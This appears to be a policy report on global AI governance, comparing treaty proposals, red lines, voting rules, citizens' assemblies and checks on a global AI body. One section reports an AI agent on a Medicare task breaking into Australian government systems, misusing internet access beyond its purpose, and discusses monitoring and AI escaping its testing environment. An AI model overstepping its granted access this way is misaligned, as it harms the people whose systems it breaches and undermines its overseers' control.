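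Several newer proposals ask governments to ban the most dangerous kinds of AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026 and to create an independent body to enforce them. No such agreement existed a year later, when the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, made a similar appeal (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). The article distinguishes the limits he described, which concern what AI can do, from the EU's existing bans, which concern how people use it, and protecting civic participation requires both.

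| Test | Ho and colleagues | Trager and colleagues | AGI panel | Red lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds governments' own use | Possible, but the focus is on accidents and misuse | Excludes military and intelligence AI | Left to a future convention | Depends on which limits governments choose |
| Verification | Anything from self-reporting to inspections | Governments check companies, and an international body checks governments | Certificates for AI systems, plus an observatory | An independent body |
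| Consequences | Possible loss of access to AI or chips | Loss of trade in AI and chips | Not among the main recommendations | Enforcement, with details still to come |
| Remedy for individuals | Not among the listed functions | Left to national liability laws | Not among the main recommendations | Not the main purpose |
| Share of AI income | Access to AI, not income | Access to AI, not income | Fair sharing of benefits, with no formula | Not the main purpose |
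| Fast revision | Suggests faster expert bodies | Wants rapid updates to standards | Wants flexible protocols | Broad bans need fewer updates |
| Timing | Small groups may act first | Agree on the structure within six months of a summit | An urgent special session | Agreement by the end of 2026 |

Trager and colleagues' proposal has the strongest enforcement, but none of the four does much for individuals or for countries that lose tax revenue. The best combination would probably apply trade rules to companies and large data centres, and monitor governments' own use of AI through visits similar to those under the torture treaty.

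### What would have changed in Australia?

Up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI recorded what had happened. A strict deadline for reporting known incidents would therefore have removed only about a third of the delay. If the company had had to report within three days of 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, still eight weeks after the breach.

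Live monitoring would have helped more. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. One later case is weak evidence, especially since the company was under intense scrutiny. Trager and colleagues' system could make such monitoring a condition of a licence, and that requirement would apply before release, when this breach happened. Ho and colleagues' governance organisation could write the same requirement, but the US government would have to adopt it. The AGI panel's certificates would have helped only if they covered internal testing.

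It is less clear that a red line would have applied. Türk said that AI which escapes its testing environment is too powerful. The Medicare agent's task apparently required the internet, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agent never escaped and only misused access it was supposed to have. Diplomats would have to agree on a definition of escape before anyone could enforce the red line.

Each of these designs would also need a firm duty to tell the affected country. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it took effect in October. A similar AI treaty could require companies to alert their own government and the affected country's at once, through an office staffed around the clock. Australia needed such an office too, because the news sat in a government inbox for nine days before it reached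 the prime minister's staff. The AGI panel's observatory could then look for patterns across countries, since each government sees only the incidents in its own. OpenAI, for example, has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

None of the designs would have made much difference to redress. Australian police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Under Trager and colleagues' system, Australia's main sanction would have been a ban on AI from the United States, which would have been wildly disproportionate to such a small breach. Fines and compensation suit a single incident better than trade penalties, which are appropriate when a country persistently fails to regulate its companies.

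Australia is planning some of this itself. On 10 November its government announced a regulator that could penalise companies for reporting incidents late or refusing independent tests. The government will also consider making it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their AI from causing harm. It wants to bring its new AI standards to parliament in 2027. The standards could work fairly well because OpenAI wants to do business in Australia, but a country with a small market would have much less influence over the company.

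The planned regulator would watch AI companies, but a government agency, Services Australia, ran the automated Robodebt scheme under an earlier name. In July, ministers listed a separate framework for the government's own automated decisions among their priorities (Fraser, 2026, *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*). An international inspector could catch every foreign agent in the Medicare portal and still miss another government scheme like Robodebt.

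### Acting while people still have leverage

Safeguards may have to take effect before most people's work stops mattering to companies and governments, because those people will find it harder to win concessions afterwards. A treaty must therefore start early enough to allow for negotiation and ratification:

latest safe start = year when leverage becomes too weak − years needed to negotiate and ratify

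Nobody knows when a treaty would need to be in force, but suppose it is 2036. If the Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect in 2027, it will have taken about five years from the first talks. Negotiations for a treaty that moved equally fast could start as late as 2031. The Chemical Weapons Convention took about 17 years, and at that pace, negotiations should have started in 2019. The treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents took six months, but it required very little of governments and followed the Chernobyl disaster.

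Some countries without leading AI companies have leverage that may not last. AI companies want access to customers in these countries, and makers of advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. If the United States and China stop needing these suppliers, other countries will have less to bargain with.

Rules about income may be easiest to agree on before anyone earns it. In 1982, when nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially, most governments agreed on a treaty to share some of the proceeds from mining it. But rich countries had much of the arrangement rewritten in 1994, and the United States never joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine in international waters under US law. An early agreement gives poorer countries a legal claim, but a powerful country can still ignore it when there is money to be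 made.

Most current work on governing AGI still consists of drafts and feasibility studies. In May 2026 Glenn listed a draft UN treaty, a feasibility study for a UN agency and model laws for national licensing as matters for discussion. Glenn also quoted Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the AGI panel and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Bengio regrets that the scientific panel has no working group on AGI, and says its members worry more about current harms, concentrated power and human rights. Treating AGI separately from these concerns is a mistake, because AGI could itself concentrate power.

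Acting early also has risks. Governments could protect jobs that AI never threatens, or write rules for today's chatbots that make little sense for later systems. They could reduce this risk by agreeing now on some rules that would take effect only when a published measure crossed a limit. For example, countries might have to start paying into an income fund once AI's share of world income passed 10%. Someone would have to measure that share and declare that it had passed the limit, and the countries that would then have to pay should not decide this alone. Rules against one-person control of weapons should take effect without waiting for a limit to be crossed, because a coup could happen first.

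## Who should decide, and what would hold a global body to account?

If an international body could inspect data centres, restrict chip sales or declare that AI's share of world income had crossed a limit, it would have power over billions of people who never voted for it. Governments disagree about whether such a body should exist. If one did, people would need a reason to accept its decisions and a way to challenge it when it was wrong.

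### What makes international authority legitimate?

Authority is legitimate when people have good reason to accept its decisions, including those they dislike. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) recommends judging both how a body makes its rules and what the rules do. A fair procedure gives people a say in the rules that affect them. Results matter too, because nobody has a reason to obey a body that achieves nothing, however fair it is. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) credits the UN's aviation agency with contributing to a dramatic fall in accidents, and most passengers accept the agency's standards without knowing who wrote them.

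A body that does good work may stop if it answers to nobody. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane argued in 2005 that accountability requires known standards, information about whether the powerful have met them, and penalties if they have not. They distinguished between accountability to those who grant power and to those affected by it. The World Bank long answered mainly to the governments that fund it. In 1993 it created an Inspection Panel to hear complaints from people harmed by its projects.

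One complaint concerned a plan to resettle about 58,000 poor farmers on land in western China that Tibetans and Mongols used. The panel found that the bank had broken its own rules. In 2000 China withdrew its request for the bank's money and said it would pay for the project itself, so although the panel had held the bank to account, it couldn't protect local people from their own government.

### Most compute in two countries, most people elsewhere

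The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters but only about a fifth of the world's people. A treaty on large data centres would be much less useful if either government stayed out, and would cover very little if both did. Yet if everyone affected had an equal say, people in other countries would have most of the votes.

AI companies can obstruct rules as well. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law. A government that ran its hospitals or tax office on foreign AI would find it much harder to resist a similar threat to withdraw service. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) expect technology companies to share power with governments, sometimes cooperating and sometimes fighting, rather than replace them. Companies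 with most of the computing power can also influence which proposals governments consider, and outsiders rarely see this.

### What governments say they want

The US government opposes global rules on principle. In 2025 the United States told a General Assembly committee that UN efforts to control AI were "counterproductive" and that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House science adviser said that governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that bureaucracies and centralised control would spoil AI's benefits. He told the Security Council in September that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He also argued that nobody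 can effectively regulate a technology they don't yet fully understand, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026).

President Trump gave a simpler reason after meeting Xi Jinping: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). There may be another motive. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* notes that the administration's AI plan aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and concludes that Kratsios would rather shrink the role of those bodies than lead them.

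The United States does accept some cooperation. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Kratsios supports sharing best practices and wants other countries to build on American AI technology.

His sovereignty argument is the best of these. Americans can vote out a Congress that regulates AI badly, but not a global regulator. However, Australians can't vote out Congress either, and an American company's agent broke into their government's website. Ignorance about AI is a reason to avoid detailed rules, though it also makes incident reports and independent tests more valuable. Trump's argument depends on the US keeping its lead. CNIPA's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* cites a Stanford report's finding that the best Chinese and American systems had "effectively closed the performance gap". CNIPA, a Chinese government agency, has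 an obvious interest in repeating this, and the United States still has far more computing power.

In May 2026, China's foreign ministry supported a central role for the UN in the global governance of AI and said that poorer countries must be able to participate effectively. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council in September that AI should not become a game for rich countries and accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He asked for a framework based on consensus, which in practice would give China a veto. In 2023, his predecessor said that countries should be free to govern AI according to their national conditions, the South China Morning Post reported. China could therefore support a UN body and still refuse to let it examine surveillance at home.

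Countries without large AI industries mostly want more influence over the rules. In September, 128 of the 194 speakers in the UN General Assembly's general debate raised AI, up from five speakers four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that developing countries must not be "mere recipients" of standards they had little part in shaping. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned of dependence on technologies and rules designed elsewhere. The Straits Times reported both statements in *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*.

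Singapore's foreign minister suggested considering a UN framework convention on AI, like the one on climate change. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called for compulsory independent tests before companies deploy new frontier models. They also asked governments to explore an institution that could set standards and help verify compliance. The Irish Times reports that more than 20 leaders backed their call, though China did not sign.

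Even if these governments had a vote, their people might not have a say in how it was used. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024. Even governments that hold fair elections may have different priorities from their citizens. *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that, in written submissions before the UN's AI dialogue in July, governments were the only group whose first priority was help with building AI skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first.

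### Equal votes, a club, overlapping bodies or national rules

Suppose an American company's AI agents keep breaking into government computers in 40 countries, and someone has to decide whether the company may go on running them.

If every state had one vote, the 40 victims would have a real say, and no country would have to accept rules written in its absence. But Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Countries with roughly 8% of the world's population could in theory form a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly. A majority also can't force powerful states to take part. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. The United States sometimes votes with everyone else on nonbinding resolutions. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports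 Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) describes one that urged rich countries to close the gap in AI.

A club of the countries that host most AI would include the governments able to stop the agents. A few members can also negotiate faster and share secrets more safely than 193 can. The Financial Action Task Force has only about 40 members, yet more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards. But the 40 victims might have no vote in an AI club, and its members might protect their own companies. The existing AI clubs also don't include both main hosts, the United States and China. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reports that the United States promotes Pax Silica, a partnership of free-market economies on AI and chip supply, as an alternative to global governance. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026)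 reports that China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 signatories.

Most AI governance today comes from several overlapping bodies with no clear centre, which political scientists call a regime complex. Tallberg and colleagues cite an inventory in which international organisations started 166 AI initiatives between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. In the example, the EU might suspend the company's agents while a UN body investigated and several victims sued. One veto couldn't stop all of this, and anyone trying to take over the system would have to capture many institutions. But the company could appeal to whichever body was most lenient, and a foreign ministry with three people working on technology couldn't attend every meeting. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp concluded in 2020 that a well-designed central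 body could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

National regulation without any global body avoids that danger and keeps lawmakers answerable to voters. Countries can also try different rules and copy the ones that work. This works well for deciding how schools use AI, but poorly for stopping foreign agents, because 40 governments would have to investigate separately and most would have too small a market to put much pressure on the company. Governments might also keep their rules weak to attract AI companies.

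Overlapping bodies with a small common core seem the best of these options. The core could collect incident reports, send inspectors and publish what they find, leaving most other rules to national and regional bodies. Its voting rule could follow the Montreal Protocol, where a two-thirds majority must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. If an AI body required majorities of host and non-host countries, neither group could impose rules on the other. The United States could still refuse to join, so other countries would have to give it a reason to, perhaps access to their markets.

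### Seats and consultation rights

Workers' delegates have voted in the International Labour Organization (ILO) since it was founded in 1919. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference, and each delegate votes separately. Adopting a binding convention takes two-thirds of the votes. If everyone votes, governments have half the votes, so even when they all agree they need support from at least a third of the other delegates.

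This gives employers a strong position too, and since 2012 they have disputed that the ILO's main convention on union freedom protects the right to strike. The arrangement also assumes that unions speak for a large part of the population. If advanced AI left most people without jobs, an AI body would also need seats for them, and it is hard to say which organisation could fairly fill those seats.

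Technology companies already have seats on some UN bodies. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* lists the early members of a commission that the UN and its telecommunications agency set up in July 2026. Salesforce's chief executive co-chairs it with Rwanda's president, and executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia have joined, but the list includes no trade unionist. The commission can't regulate anyone, and companies have knowledge that governments need. But a body with the power to regulate companies should take evidence from them without letting them vote on the rules.

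Consultation rights are easier to grant than seats, but also easier to ignore. The UN's dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before its meeting in July. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) say in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that a plan from their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, informed an earlier UN report recommending a scientific panel. That may be true, but they aren't the best judges of their organisation's influence.

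The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people firmer rights over environmental decisions in nearly 50 countries. Governments must publish information, hear the public before they decide and let people go to court. Anyone can complain to the convention's compliance committee, and campaign groups can nominate candidates for it. In 2010 the committee found that going to court over the environment was too expensive in Britain. Partly as a result, England and Wales introduced a cap, normally £5,000, on the costs that individuals must pay if they lose these cases. A similar committee could hear complaints from people who had no chance to comment on AI that decides their benefits.

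### A global assembly chosen by lot

In 2021 campaigners and researchers ran a Global Assembly of 100 ordinary people on the climate crisis. A computer picked 100 points at random on a population map, with crowded places more likely to be chosen. Local organisations recruited several candidates near each point, and a second lottery chose members so that the group roughly matched the world's population in sex, age and education. The members came from about 50 countries and met online, with interpreters, for nearly 70 hours.

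The members wrote a declaration and presented it at that year's UN climate summit in Glasgow. According to Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026), UN secretary-general António Guterres praised the assembly, but the declaration had no effect. It also says a study two years later set out its many problems. Internazionale blames politicians for ignoring it. The organisers' timing didn't help either, since the assembly kept meeting until December, a month after the summit ended. No government had promised beforehand to respond.

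Even a perfect lottery leaves out most small countries. If a country has a share p of the world's population, the chance that an assembly of 100 includes at least one of its people is:

1 − (1 − p)^100

That comes to about 75% for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and about 0.5% for Belize. An assembly can represent humanity reasonably well without representing every country, so it would work better alongside a body of states than in place of one.

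In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes an assembly on AI that would be independent of AI companies and national governments. Independence would protect members from pressure, but nobody would have to listen to them. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants to build community assemblies and global deliberation into official AI governance, which would give members a better chance of being heard.

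Companies can also run such exercises. In December 2022 Meta had more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discuss bullying in virtual reality, but Meta chose the subject and kept the final decision.

An AI body could commit to voting on each of an assembly's recommendations within, say, three months, and to publishing its reasons for any it rejects. This would slow the body down a little. It should still be free to reject recommendations, because 100 people with a few weeks to learn about AI will sometimes recommend things that don't work. The public may also prefer experts. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI.

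### Could the global body itself take power?

To control advanced AI everywhere, a global body would need to know where the large chips were, enter any data centre and order systems to shut down. A group that captured this body could switch off everyone else's AI and keep its own running. When a small group seizes one country, foreign governments can impose sanctions or help its opponents, but no government would be outside the reach of a global body. If the body also replaced its inspectors with AI agents, it would have few staff left who could refuse an unlawful order.

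This is a serious danger, and good intentions would not remove it. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council that countries must cooperate against the concentration of power, misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Badly designed measures against misuse and loss of control could make the concentration of power much worse.

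Doing nothing would also leave power concentrated, in a few companies and two governments. The better response is to give the global body fewer powers. If it could inspect, publish and certify, but not run or shut down anyone's AI, it would be much less useful to someone plotting to seize power. Governments and courts would handle enforcement, but they would be slower in an emergency, and a government could refuse to act against itself. I think these drawbacks are acceptable when the aim is to protect rights, since stopping a secret police force from misusing AI requires inspectors and judges more than the power to shut down AI worldwide. They are harder to accept when AI agents are attacking hospitals in many countries at once.

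### Five limits and what they cost

If governments gave a global body stronger powers, they could limit its mandate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council that governments should make narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A body that only enforced that ban would have little excuse to read anyone's messages, and governments might agree to it fairly quickly. But it would not help a dissident under AI surveillance or a country that had lost its tax revenue, and it would need new permission to deal with an unforeseen danger.

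Governments could also divide control, so that no single institution could issue an order alone. Suppose each of three institutions would wrongly approve an abusive order 10% of the time and would approve a justified one 90% of the time. If they judge independently:

| Who must approve? | Abusive orders that go through | Justified orders that go through |
|---|---|---|
| One institution | 10% | 90% |
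| All three | 0.1% | 73% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 97% |

Requiring all three institutions to approve would block more than a quarter of justified orders. A two-out-of-three rule does better than a single institution on both counts, though it costs more and may take longer. The numbers are invented. The advantage also depends on the institutions being independent. If one government controlled two of them, or if all three relied on the same AI model for advice, they would tend to make the same mistakes.

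The UN Security Council can already bind every member state, but it divides control badly. Any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and the Stimson Center points out that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. The United States and China could each block action against their own AI, while India, Brazil and Nigeria could not.

Outsiders could notice abuse more easily if the body published its rules, votes and reasons, including the arguments of members who disagreed. But announcing an inspection of a data centre in advance would give its operators time to hide things, and a full report might reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses that hackers could use. The body could publish decisions at once and sensitive details a year or two later, but then outsiders would sometimes learn of a mistake too late to stop it.

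People and companies also need a court that can overturn the body's decisions. In October 2001 the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and countries froze his assets. He could not see the evidence or appeal to any UN court. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that Europe had violated his rights by freezing his assets in this way. The next year the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to examine such cases, and in 2012 the Council took Kadi off the list.

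The treaty creating the global body would have to let courts hear cases against it, because the UN and many other international organisations are normally immune from lawsuits. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people, but US courts dismissed the victims' claims because of that immunity. Judicial review takes time, and governments may refuse to show intelligence to judges. One compromise would let the body suspend an AI system immediately but end the suspension after 14 days unless a court confirmed it. A company might then lose two weeks' business to a mistaken suspension, and a court that lacked technical knowledge might allow a dangerous system back into use.

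If the body's powers expired unless governments renewed them, perhaps every five years, it could not keep them simply because governments failed to agree on removing them. But expiry dates also give governments that fear an investigation a chance to end it. In 2015 the Security Council set up a team to establish who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, and the next month its mandate ran out because Russia had vetoed the renewal. In June 2018, over Russia's objections, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to have the convention's own organisation name those responsible. An AI body could avoid a similar veto if renewing its powers took a majority of host countries and a majority of the others. Even then, companies might delay complying in the last year before a vote, hoping the rules would lapse.
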